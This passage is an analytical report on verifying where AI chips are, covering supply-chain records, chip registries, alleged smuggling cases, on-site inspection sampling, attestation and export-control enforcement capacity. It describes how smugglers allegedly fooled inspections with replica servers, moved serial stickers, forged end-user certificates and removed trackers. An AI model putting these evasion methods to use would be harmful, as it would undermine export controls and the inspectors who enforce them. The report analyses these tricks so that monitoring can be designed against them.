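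Colossus was built in four months, a quarter to a third of the usual time. A careful move of 100,000 chips takes about as long, so an owner could convert a factory while emptying the old site. A monitor who reviews the list of possible destinations once a year could miss the whole project. However, xAI could order equipment openly, negotiate with the local utility and hire as many contractors as it wanted, advantages that a secret site would lack.

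### At sea and in orbit

Floating and undersea data centers work, but the known examples are small. Nautilus Data Technologies opened a data center of about 7 MW, cooled by river water, on a barge in Stockton, California, in 2021. Microsoft sank a sealed cylinder off Scotland's Orkney islands in 2018 and raised it two years later. The cylinder held more than 800 servers and drew about a quarter of a megawatt.

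A barge would worry a monitor more than a cylinder on the seabed. A tug could take it to another country with the racks, cables and cooling still connected, avoiding most of the work that makes a move slow. The barge would still need a generator on board or a berth with several megawatts of power, and few enough ports have that much to spare that a monitor could watch them. A seabed cylinder is harder to inspect because nobody can open it to count the chips. But it also needs a power cable and a ship to lift it, so its owner would find it hard to swap a few servers quietly.

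Orbital computing is at a much earlier stage. The startup Starcloud put a satellite with a single H100 into orbit in November 2025. A 10 MW cluster would need large radiators to shed the heat and about 25,000 square meters of solar panels, assuming the panels convert 30% of the sunlight into electricity. An object or swarm of that size would be easy to spot from the ground, and its owner could not plausibly bring the chips back down to use elsewhere. Inspectors could count the satellites but not look inside them, so they would have to check the hardware before launch.

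### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

Physical danger is another reason to choose a site carefully or to leave one. On March 1, 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and that the resulting firefighting caused water damage. One site lost 14 server racks, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. A second Bahrain site was damaged in April.

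Recovery has been slow. In September, Amazon said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, and was still working on two other UAE sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that five services had been restored at each location, while more than 130 were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain.

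As far as anyone has reported, only data left the Gulf. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, and most of those in the UAE did so using backups or copies they could still reach. The UAE relaxed its strict rules to let some organizations store data abroad. Neither Amazon's statements nor the press coverage mentions anyone shipping servers out, but this is only weak evidence that no one did, because owners have little reason to announce such a shipment.

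Amazon would have had good reason to leave its servers where they were, since fire and water had ruined some of them and its data centers elsewhere could take over. An AI company might decide differently. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity, measured by the power of the computing equipment, costs $38 billion to build, of which $26 billion goes to servers and network equipment. The owner of a threatened 100 MW site could therefore truck out about $2.6 billion of hardware, leaving behind $1.2 billion of land, buildings and fixed equipment. Evacuating early would make sense if the owner had somewhere to plug the machines in and permission to take them there. A war would also give smugglers a good excuse for hurried shipments, so a monitor should expect genuine evacuations and smuggling at the same time.

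So far, the strikes have affected plans more than existing clusters. Construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). But the UAE is rethinking its 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) describes the new design as a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of a single ten-square-mile campus. Officials have also suggested building underground. The plan is not final, but if the UAE divided the campus into 100 MW sites, inspectors would have 50 places to visit.

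## Following hardware from the factory to the data center

A monitor can follow the hardware from the factory instead of searching every building that could host a cluster. Nearly all advanced AI chips start at one company, TSMC, but a chip may pass through half a dozen firms in several countries before anyone switches it on in a data center. Each firm keeps records of its own step, and few can see the others' records.

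### The records at each handover

TSMC makes the processors and packages most of them with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Each type of chip needs a fixed number of memory stacks, so an inspector with access to both TSMC's and the memory makers' records could check TSMC's output against the memory deliveries. Hiding a large batch of chips at this stage would be hard, and the smuggling cases described below all begin later.

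Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte build the chips into servers and racks. They give each machine a serial number and normally keep a list of the parts inside. Some of this assembly happens in Johor, Malaysia, where Super Micro can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). Not all of those racks hold AI chips, but with so many legitimate shipments, a few pallets of servers leaving Malaysia do not look unusual.

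| Step | Record | Who holds it | How the trail breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | counts of wafers, memory stacks and finished chips | TSMC, memory makers, chip designer | rarely does |
| Server assembly | serial number and parts list | server maker | the maker won't name its customer |
| Sale and resale | invoice, end-user certificate | the two parties to each sale | a front company buys and sells on |
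| Freight | air waybill, packing list | forwarder and carrier | a new forwarder issues new papers in a transit country |
| Customs | description, product code, value, recipient | customs offices, trade-data firms | someone lies on the form, and the two countries don't compare notes |
| Installation | warranty start date, site check, loan filing | server maker, owner, lender | the hardware leaves again after the check |

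Monitors usually lose track of hardware when it is resold. A server maker's invoice names the maker's own customer, but if that customer resells the machine, only the new buyer and seller have the next invoice. An Nvidia spokesperson said in 2024 that "we cannot track products after they are sold," according to Deccan Herald's *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*. Even with the first invoice, a monitor can be wrong about where the hardware is. Singapore accounted for nearly 18% of Nvidia's sales in 2025 although it has few end users, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*.

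Sellers try to learn where hardware will end up by asking for an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use it and where. These certificates are easy to forge. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes a US case in which prosecutors allege that three men faked certificates for buyers in Thailand. The men allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, but a company's compliance checks stopped the sale, and a later order for 500 more also failed. In another case, prosecutors say a scheme used a fake real-estate company in Tampa, Florida, as a front to send 400 Nvidia A100 chips, the predecessor to the H100, to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

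Customs officers can inspect the goods as well as the papers, but they open few boxes. The product code helps them only a little in identifying AI servers, because ordinary servers can share the same code. In June 2026, Malaysian customs stopped 72 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). The exporter had declared the servers, worth about $180,000 each, as computer components.

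Smugglers can also tamper with serial numbers. GZERO Media reports that federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that allegedly took Nvidia labels off $160 million worth of shipments. A chip also has an electronic identifier, but an inspector generally has to power up the machine to read it.

### The Shanghai rack and the "storage chassis"

Bloomberg identified the GB300 rack in Shanghai, who had it and where it was from just two records, the loan filing and the warranty database. The borrower was a company called Shanghai Shuoyao, and the rack was at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data center with ties to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, according to The Straits Times. Only Gigabyte's private sales records would show who first bought the rack, and no public record covers the time between that sale and the loan.

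Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, cites Malaysian trade records that list GB300 chips at about $45,000 each, or $3.2 million for the 72 in a rack. The loan was about $13.5 million, so the bank may have taken other hardware as collateral too.

The $11 million air shipment from Malaysia went to Shanghai Kezhan, another company with hardware at the same site. The shipment's customs record was inconsistent. The exporter or its agent described the goods as "storage chassis," the housing for a storage server, but the product code, 847150, was the one for computing servers. The unit price of $264,108 also fits a server and is far too high for a chassis. Anyone who compared the description with the price had reason to inspect the shipment. The available customs data include no serial number, so the reporters could not identify the maker, and the price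 is only indirect evidence of what was inside.

Chinese customs officers had little reason to act on the mismatch, because trading in restricted chips is legal in China. Malaysian officers could have stopped the flight, but they may have seen paperwork with different details.

The two trails lead to different companies, and neither shows how the rack reached Shanghai. Bloomberg, which investigated both, writes that it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted Nvidia hardware to the site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

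New York Times reporters Zhao, Wee and colleagues then used serial numbers on a larger scale in *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, tracing nearly 400 servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. Twenty-eight of the servers held Blackwell chips, and most of the rest held H100s or H200s, a later Hopper chip with more memory. The warranties on most of the H100 and H200 servers began between March 2024 and August 2025, according to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*. The US did not allow H200 sales to China until December 2025 and still does not allow H100 sales. The warranty start dates are good evidence of when the servers were first sold, but they do not show when the servers entered China.

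This method misses owners who paid cash, and how well it works for other hardware depends on what borrowers write down. Shanghai Kezhan listed 32 H200 servers without serial numbers, which makes them harder to trace. Reuters found filings that covered up to 764 servers and computing modules worth $270 million, but they do not prove that the machines contained restricted chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms financed $270 million in AI servers*. One entry hints that some did, because it gives the combined speed of 1,024 chips as 989 petaflops, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, which is what an H100 or H200 achieves with 16-bit numbers.

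### Counting Megaspeed's chips

Investigators of Megaspeed have mostly compared total chip counts instead of tracking individual machines. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it cataloged hardware equivalent to about 86,000 chips.

The missing 50,000 chips could have been in storage or on their way to a site rather than in China. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had since checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found there. According to Stanciuc, two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

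Nvidia also says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300 chips that November. Jensen Huang told senators on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road," with a customer of a customer's customer.

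### What a chip registry would add

A chip registry would let officials look up much of what they would otherwise have to investigate. In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, officials would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data center. They would normally refuse transfers to anywhere outside the scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of production.

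A registry would have shown the last declared holder of the Shanghai rack within minutes, whether or not Gigabyte wanted to help. It would also have let officials compare a count of the chips at each Megaspeed site with a running balance of chips bought, sold and scrapped. At present, even the chip designer's figures can be very incomplete. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low.

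The registry would have to list individual chips, or at least trays. If it listed only racks, an owner could ship the trays abroad and leave the registered rack in place. The people making the entries could also falsify them, so inspectors would still have to check some entries against the hardware.

Chips already in use are harder to register because the registry would depend on their owners to come forward, including the owners of the roughly 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not link to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking of new chips to keep working even if a forbidden training run needs fewer of them, although a smaller theft in transit would then matter more. They assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal and commercial obstacles. That is a large omission, since Gigabyte's refusal to name a buyer is such an obstacle. A server maker's customer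 list is valuable to its rivals, and an international registry would have to hold every maker's list.

### Are the systems too big to smuggle?

Jensen Huang's argument about size dates to at least May 2025, when he said that a rack-scale Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so "you're not going to be putting that in your pocket or your backpack," according to NDTV Profit's *Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials*. That is true, but freight companies routinely move objects that heavy.

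Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group allegedly produced false papers stating that the servers would stay in Taiwan. Seventy-four of them reached China, 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Customs officers stopped the other 56, which the exporter had declared as bound for Japan.

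Size seems to have made little difference to either outcome. If the servers weigh about as much as Nvidia's own B300 machine, all 74 would weigh 15 tonnes boxed and fit in a single trailer. The group allegedly needed paperwork and insiders. According to the prosecutors' document, company staff must check the customer's site for purchases of more than eight such servers. Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorized the release of the hardware, and say that some defendants built fake websites and set up a company in Japan. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation with investigators.

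The Taiwan case does not refute Huang's claim about racks, because a rack weighs about nine times as much as one of these servers. The Shanghai rack is better evidence against the claim because it did reach the city, though nobody has explained whether it arrived whole or as trays. Huang has since stopped denying that smuggling happens. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he told the Senate committee, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

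Heavy hardware has one advantage for a monitor, which is that shipping it usually creates records. A traveler could carry a few chips in a suitcase without any papers, and Epoch AI's list of alleged smugglers includes a college student with six A100s. But a boxed server weighing 200 kg normally travels as freight, with a waybill and a customs declaration. A smuggler has to falsify those documents, and investigators can compare them with other records years later.

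### Trackers hidden in shipments

A tracking device shows where a shipment went even if every document is false. US authorities have secretly placed trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China, according to a Reuters report carried by The Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). BIS is typically involved, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may take part. US agents have used trackers for decades on other controlled goods, such as airplane parts.

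In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. Resellers know to look for them. One source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro machines, and said some of the trackers were about the size of a smartphone. Nvidia said it does not put secret trackers in its products, and Dell said it was unaware of any government program to place trackers in shipments. Super Micro would not discuss its security practices.

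The trackers can show where a shipment went between two invoices and help prosecutors build a case, but they are a poor way to monitor chips in general. Agents have to suspect a shipment before they tag it, and a tracker in the packaging stays behind when a crew unpacks the server. A reseller who finds a tracker could also leave it in a Malaysian warehouse and send the servers on, and the misleading signal would be worse than having none.

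### How many chips smugglers have diverted

Documented cases add up to small numbers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers bundled the chips into larger contracts and went through companies without credentials. Fifty-six chips would fill only seven servers. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the records.

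China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is about 240 times the value of C4ADS's 50 shipments. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling. Some of it could be innocent, since importing countries usually record where goods were made and exporting countries record where they are going next. A server built in Johor and sold through Singapore could therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's figures as an export to Singapore.

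Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents combines two calculations. The first starts from alleged diversions outside China, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts these for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scales up to account for undetected cases. The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, 100,000 confirmed H100-equivalents imply 400,000 in total. At a detection rate of 10% they imply a million, and at 80% only 125,000. The median estimate from this first calculation is 530,000.

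The other calculation multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five sellers with 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges, would sell 120,000. Epoch AI then adds chips that bypass the market because the end user arranges the import, and reaches a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

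The two results are close, but each has a range spanning roughly a factor of ten, so the ranges were likely to overlap anyway. In the evidence from outside China, almost 90% of the alleged total comes from two cases, the US indictment of people linked to Super Micro and the gap in Megaspeed's inventory. No court has ruled on either, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

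Other estimates differ widely. CNAS (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, forecast that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or possibly a few thousand. CNAS (2025) estimated the number for 2024 at around 140,000. In mid-2025, US officials thought that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS model through 2025.

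| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2023 | hundreds of chips | up to low thousands | best guess |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | model extrapolating from known cases |
| US officials, in RCR Wireless | to mid-2025 | 25,000 chips | – | not published |
| ChinaTalk, in Epoch AI | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million | CNAS model projected forward |
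| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million | alleged diversions and black-market sales |

The officials' figure is hard to assess because it has no method behind it. The three larger estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. Epoch AI's estimate is the most thorough. A monitor can reasonably plan for several hundred thousand missing H100-equivalents while treating the exact number as unknown.

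In July 2025 Nvidia still said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. It has also argued that smuggled systems are of little use because it provides no service or support for them. In May 2026 a spokesperson called diversion "a recipe for failure," Gerut reports.

Buyers in China seem to disagree. The Financial Times found sellers there asking about $489,000 for a machine the size of a large suitcase, around 50% more than similar products cost in the US. Some sellers offered to test the chips first. Shanghai Shuoyao, the company that pledged the rack, has advertised for engineers to work on H100s and H200s. The lack of support is probably a bigger problem for a liquid-cooled rack than for an eight-chip server, which a competent local technician can keep running.

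## Checking on site that the hardware is still there

Shipping records can show that servers reached a data center, but a monitor usually has to send someone to check whether they are still there. How useful the visit is depends on what the inspector does. Conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with fake servers for inspectors to count, in a case that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 calls the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

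### How an inspection works

An inspector starts with an inventory that lists every server or tray with its serial number, chips and place in the building. The owner's list is not enough, because an owner who has secretly sold a server can also delete it from the list. The inspector should compare the list with the server maker's sales records or, if one existed, a chip registry.

The next step is to pick machines at random from the list and ask the owner to produce them. A sample drawn from the machines standing in the hall could never include a missing one. Drawing the sample after arriving also helps, because the owner then has no time to prepare those particular machines. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, recommends first checking that the number of servers is right, which reveals empty racks, and then examining a few random ones closely, which reveals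 fakes.

The inspector checks the serial number on each chosen machine's label against the list. Labels come off easily, so the inspector should also read the number stored in the machine's electronics, which requires the machine to be on. Most machines in a working data center are already running, but few warehouses have a suitable power supply next to the pallets. In a warehouse, the inspector could have a few machines taken to a test bench, or refuse to count stored machines as verified until the owner installs them.

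A machine that starts up could still contain the wrong chips, so the inspector can demand attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The number is new each time, so a recording of an old answer would fail. The owner could still cheat by forwarding the number to the real server in another country and passing back its answer, so the inspector should unplug the machine's network cables during the test. That would briefly interrupt any training run. Attestation is also the basis for checking locations remotely.

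Before leaving, the inspector can put numbered seals on racks and crates that nobody needs to open. The next inspector then only has to re-examine hardware whose seal has been broken or replaced. Seals work better on spare servers in storage than on racks in a busy hall, which technicians often have to open to replace failed parts. In the hall, the inspector could require the owner to log repairs and keep the removed parts for the next visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to develop.

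Cameras work best at the doors and loading docks, where they can record hardware leaving without filming anyone's screens. Moving 10,000 H100s takes at least 15 truckloads, which would be hard to miss. But a camera can't show what is inside a closed box, and an owner who controls the recording can edit it. The monitor therefore needs cameras that detect tampering and sign their images.

The last step is to come back without notice, since everything up to this point establishes only what was there on one day.

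### How many machines to check

If a fraction f of the listed machines is missing, each random check has a 1 − f chance of finding its machine present. The chance that n checks all find their machines present is about (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one missing machine is about 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share missing | Chance with 30 checks | Chance with 100 checks | Checks for a 95% chance |
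|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | about 3,000 |

The formula assumes that the site is much bigger than the sample, so a smaller site needs somewhat fewer checks. If 13 of 1,250 servers are missing, about 260 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server. If each check took 15 minutes, one inspector could make 30 in a working day, and 300 would take more than nine working days.

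Large sites are the hardest to check this way. Thirteen servers, which hold 104 chips, are about 1% of a 10,000-chip cluster but only about 0.1% of a 100,000-chip cluster, so an inspector needs about ten times as many checks to notice that they are missing from the larger one. This is a good reason to count every machine as well. A complete count would find 13 gaps at either site, unless the owner had filled them.

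All of these probabilities assume that the inspector can tell a real machine from a replica. If a check exposes a replica with probability d, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − f × d)^n. With 10% of the machines replaced by replicas and an inspector who spots one replica in ten, 30 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, the same as if 1% were replaced and the inspector spotted every replica. An inspector who only reads labels may never find one, however many machines are on the list.

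Attestation could make most of the sampling unnecessary. In a running cluster, an inspector could send a challenge to every chip at once, then use the physical sample to confirm that the responses came from machines in the room.

### The fake servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024 and 2025 they had a Southeast Asian company buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and they diverted large quantities to China. Super Micro is not a defendant.

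Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, so the claims about them remain allegations.

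The servers faced three checks in about a year, according to the indictment described in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). Super Micro's compliance team began the first audit in late 2024, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor to carry it out. Before a stricter audit in August 2025, Sun and Chang allegedly set up non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. Sun reported afterwards that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Super Micro's compliance worker was allegedly off site at the time, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for.

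BIS made the third check itself, in December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing replicas for the check, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them. Sun allegedly introduced himself to the BIS officer as "Michael" from the buyer's law firm. The Department of Justice describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether it deceived the officer.

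Switching machines on would have exposed the replicas, but matching serial numbers would not have, because Sun allegedly took more care over the stickers than over any other part of the scheme. If all 2,107 units were replicas, switching on one would have been enough. If only a tenth were, switching on 30 at random would have given a 96% chance of finding at least one.

An inspector could also have asked where the buyer planned to plug the servers in. If the 2,107 units were eight-chip H100 servers, they would have drawn up to 21 MW, not counting cooling. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data center space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). An inspector could have tested that claim by visiting the addresses on the leases, without opening any boxes.

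None of these steps works if the inspector is absent or friendly to the party being inspected. A monitor can make this less likely by assigning inspectors at random, sending them in pairs and requiring results that an absent inspector could not produce, such as signed answers from the chips. Staff can also provide information. Sun allegedly said that staging the August audit would take about 100 people, forklift operators and a shuttle bus. It would be hard to keep that many people quiet. Baker and colleagues propose interviews and whistleblower protection as part of a verification system, but caution that the results depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay.

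### The data centers that allegedly disappeared

A second reported trick would fool even a careful inspector who visits only once. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was developing a model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Its six unnamed sources said that the chips first went to data centers in countries allowed to buy them, and that smugglers then took the servers apart and brought the pieces into China.

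The smugglers waited until the equipment's suppliers had inspected it, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* adds that shell companies set up the data centers to full specification, and that contractors for Nvidia's partners came to confirm that the installation worked and complied with export rules. Nvidia called the idea of such "phantom datacenters" far-fetched and said it had seen no substantiation and received no tips about them, but that it pursues any tip it receives.

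The smuggling logistics are quite plausible. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* says the operation relied on eight-chip servers because they are easier to move and maintain. Four thousand chips would fill 500 of these servers, which would fit in about six trucks. Tom's Hardware mentions suitcases, and although a whole server is much too heavy for one, an eight-chip B200 board weighs 32 kg, about the most airlines accept as a single checked bag.

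The profit could also pay for the pretense. At the black-market price the Financial Times found, a seller would make very roughly $160,000 more per server than in the US, or $80 million on 500 servers. That would easily cover a few months' rent and a crew to install and remove the machines. The account of emptied data centers is still unconfirmed, since it rests on anonymous sources and nobody has publicly identified one of the sites.

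If the account is accurate, serial numbers, power tests and attestation would not have raised an alarm, because the servers were real and in the right place when they were checked. An unannounced return visit would have found an empty hall. A camera on the loading dock would have recorded the servers leaving, and if it had sent its images to the monitor immediately, customs officers might have had time to stop them. A contractor who checks an installation once, mainly to see that it works, neither makes a return visit nor watches the loading dock.

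### Scheduled and unannounced visits

Advance notice helps with some kinds of cheating more than others. An owner with undeclared servers can hide them in a day by trucking them elsewhere. An owner whose servers are already in another country probably cannot get them back that quickly, but might have replicas ready. The replicas in the Super Micro case had allegedly been in use since August, so Sun mainly had to relabel them for the December visit.

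An owner with two sites but only enough servers for one can also truck them to whichever site the inspector is visiting next. Relabeling the servers would get around a check of serial numbers, but attestation would reveal that the same chips had appeared at both sites. Visiting both sites on the same day would also expose the shortage.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses both scheduled and short-notice inspections. During scheduled inspections, it checks the operator's accounts when the material is easiest to measure. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that most countries have accepted, inspectors can also demand access to a site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. At some uranium enrichment plants, they can reach the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking. The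 delay gives the operator time to cover sensitive equipment. A data center owner could use the same two hours to clear screens and lock away documents, but could not replace 1,250 servers in that time.

Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal experience, makes the same point in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* about a US bill that lists "periodic" on-site audits as one way to secure exported chips. Rehman argues that visits must be random or at very short notice because owners could otherwise move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive. This is right, but auditors who arrive unannounced also need the right to enter. A US officer in Malaysia has no power to force entry into a data center, so the buyer would have to agree to such visits as a condition of the sale.

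### How often to visit

The IAEA bases its inspection goals on how quickly a country could turn each material into a weapon. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. For AI chips, the comparable period is the time it takes to move a cluster plus the time the owner needs to run it.

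Inspectors who visit at random times must average about three visits in a given period to have a 95% chance of coming at least once during it. To catch a two-week move of 10,000 chips in progress, they would have to come about every five days on average, or more than 70 times a year. Few owners would accept that, so the monitor would do better to rely on cameras to detect a move as it happens.

Monthly visits are more realistic and would still limit what an owner could gain by moving the chips. They give a 95% chance of a visit within three months of the first truck leaving. 10,000 H100s would need at least nine months to finish a training run the size of Grok 4's, so the monitor would probably learn of the move before the run was a third complete. With 100,000 chips, the run could take as little as a month, but a hurried move would add three to six weeks, so the chance of a visit before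 the run finished would be roughly 80 to 90%.

A prompt visit is useful to an export-control agency mainly because it can stop the next shipment. Liaw allegedly placed new orders within days of the August audit, and $510 million of servers had allegedly gone to China within a few weeks that spring.

### What BIS can afford

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. These cover every kind of controlled product, and Grunewald thinks very few are routine checks on AI chips. Officers posted abroad made about 88% of the checks. Axios (2025) reported 12 such officers in June 2025, which works out at about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days. An officer at that pace has time to look at a few machines and some paperwork, but not to test 300 servers. Grunewald counts one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the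 region where most of the alleged smuggling routes begin.

The checks that BIS orders don't always happen. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed all 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. Even in the busiest year, they covered 0.0125% of exports of all kinds. Ninety-nine of the checks were still open in the BIS database, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors, because the database cannot alert anyone to an overdue check. In 13 cases, BIS had also failed to put the Chinese parties on its watch list after an unsatisfactory result. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

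Checking AI chips properly would take more visits but not much money. Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $3,000 per visit. The number of visits needed depends on how concentrated the chips are. If all sites were the same size and each needed three random visits in six months, the 420 visits in that period would cover 140 sites with about 7,000 chips each. The same million chips spread over 1,000 sites would need about seven times as many visits.

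About 18% of the computing power added since 2022 is outside the US and China. If the same share of the world's 20.2 million AI chips is there, Grunewald's rate implies roughly 3,000 visits a year, well above the number of checks BIS now makes on all goods combined. They would cost about $9 million, or 4% of the $235 million that BIS received for fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. At the current pace, 3,000 visits would take 22 officers, and more if they tested machines thoroughly. BIS has asked Congress for money to raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to over 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*.

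Grunewald would leave most inspections to private auditors accredited by BIS and hired by the importers. This system would grow with the chip trade, but it would let the companies under inspection choose and pay their inspectors, which is a serious weakness given the alleged "friendly" audit. BIS would approve the auditors' plans and could penalize auditors who did not follow them. It could further reduce the conflict of interest by assigning the auditors itself and repeating some of their visits.

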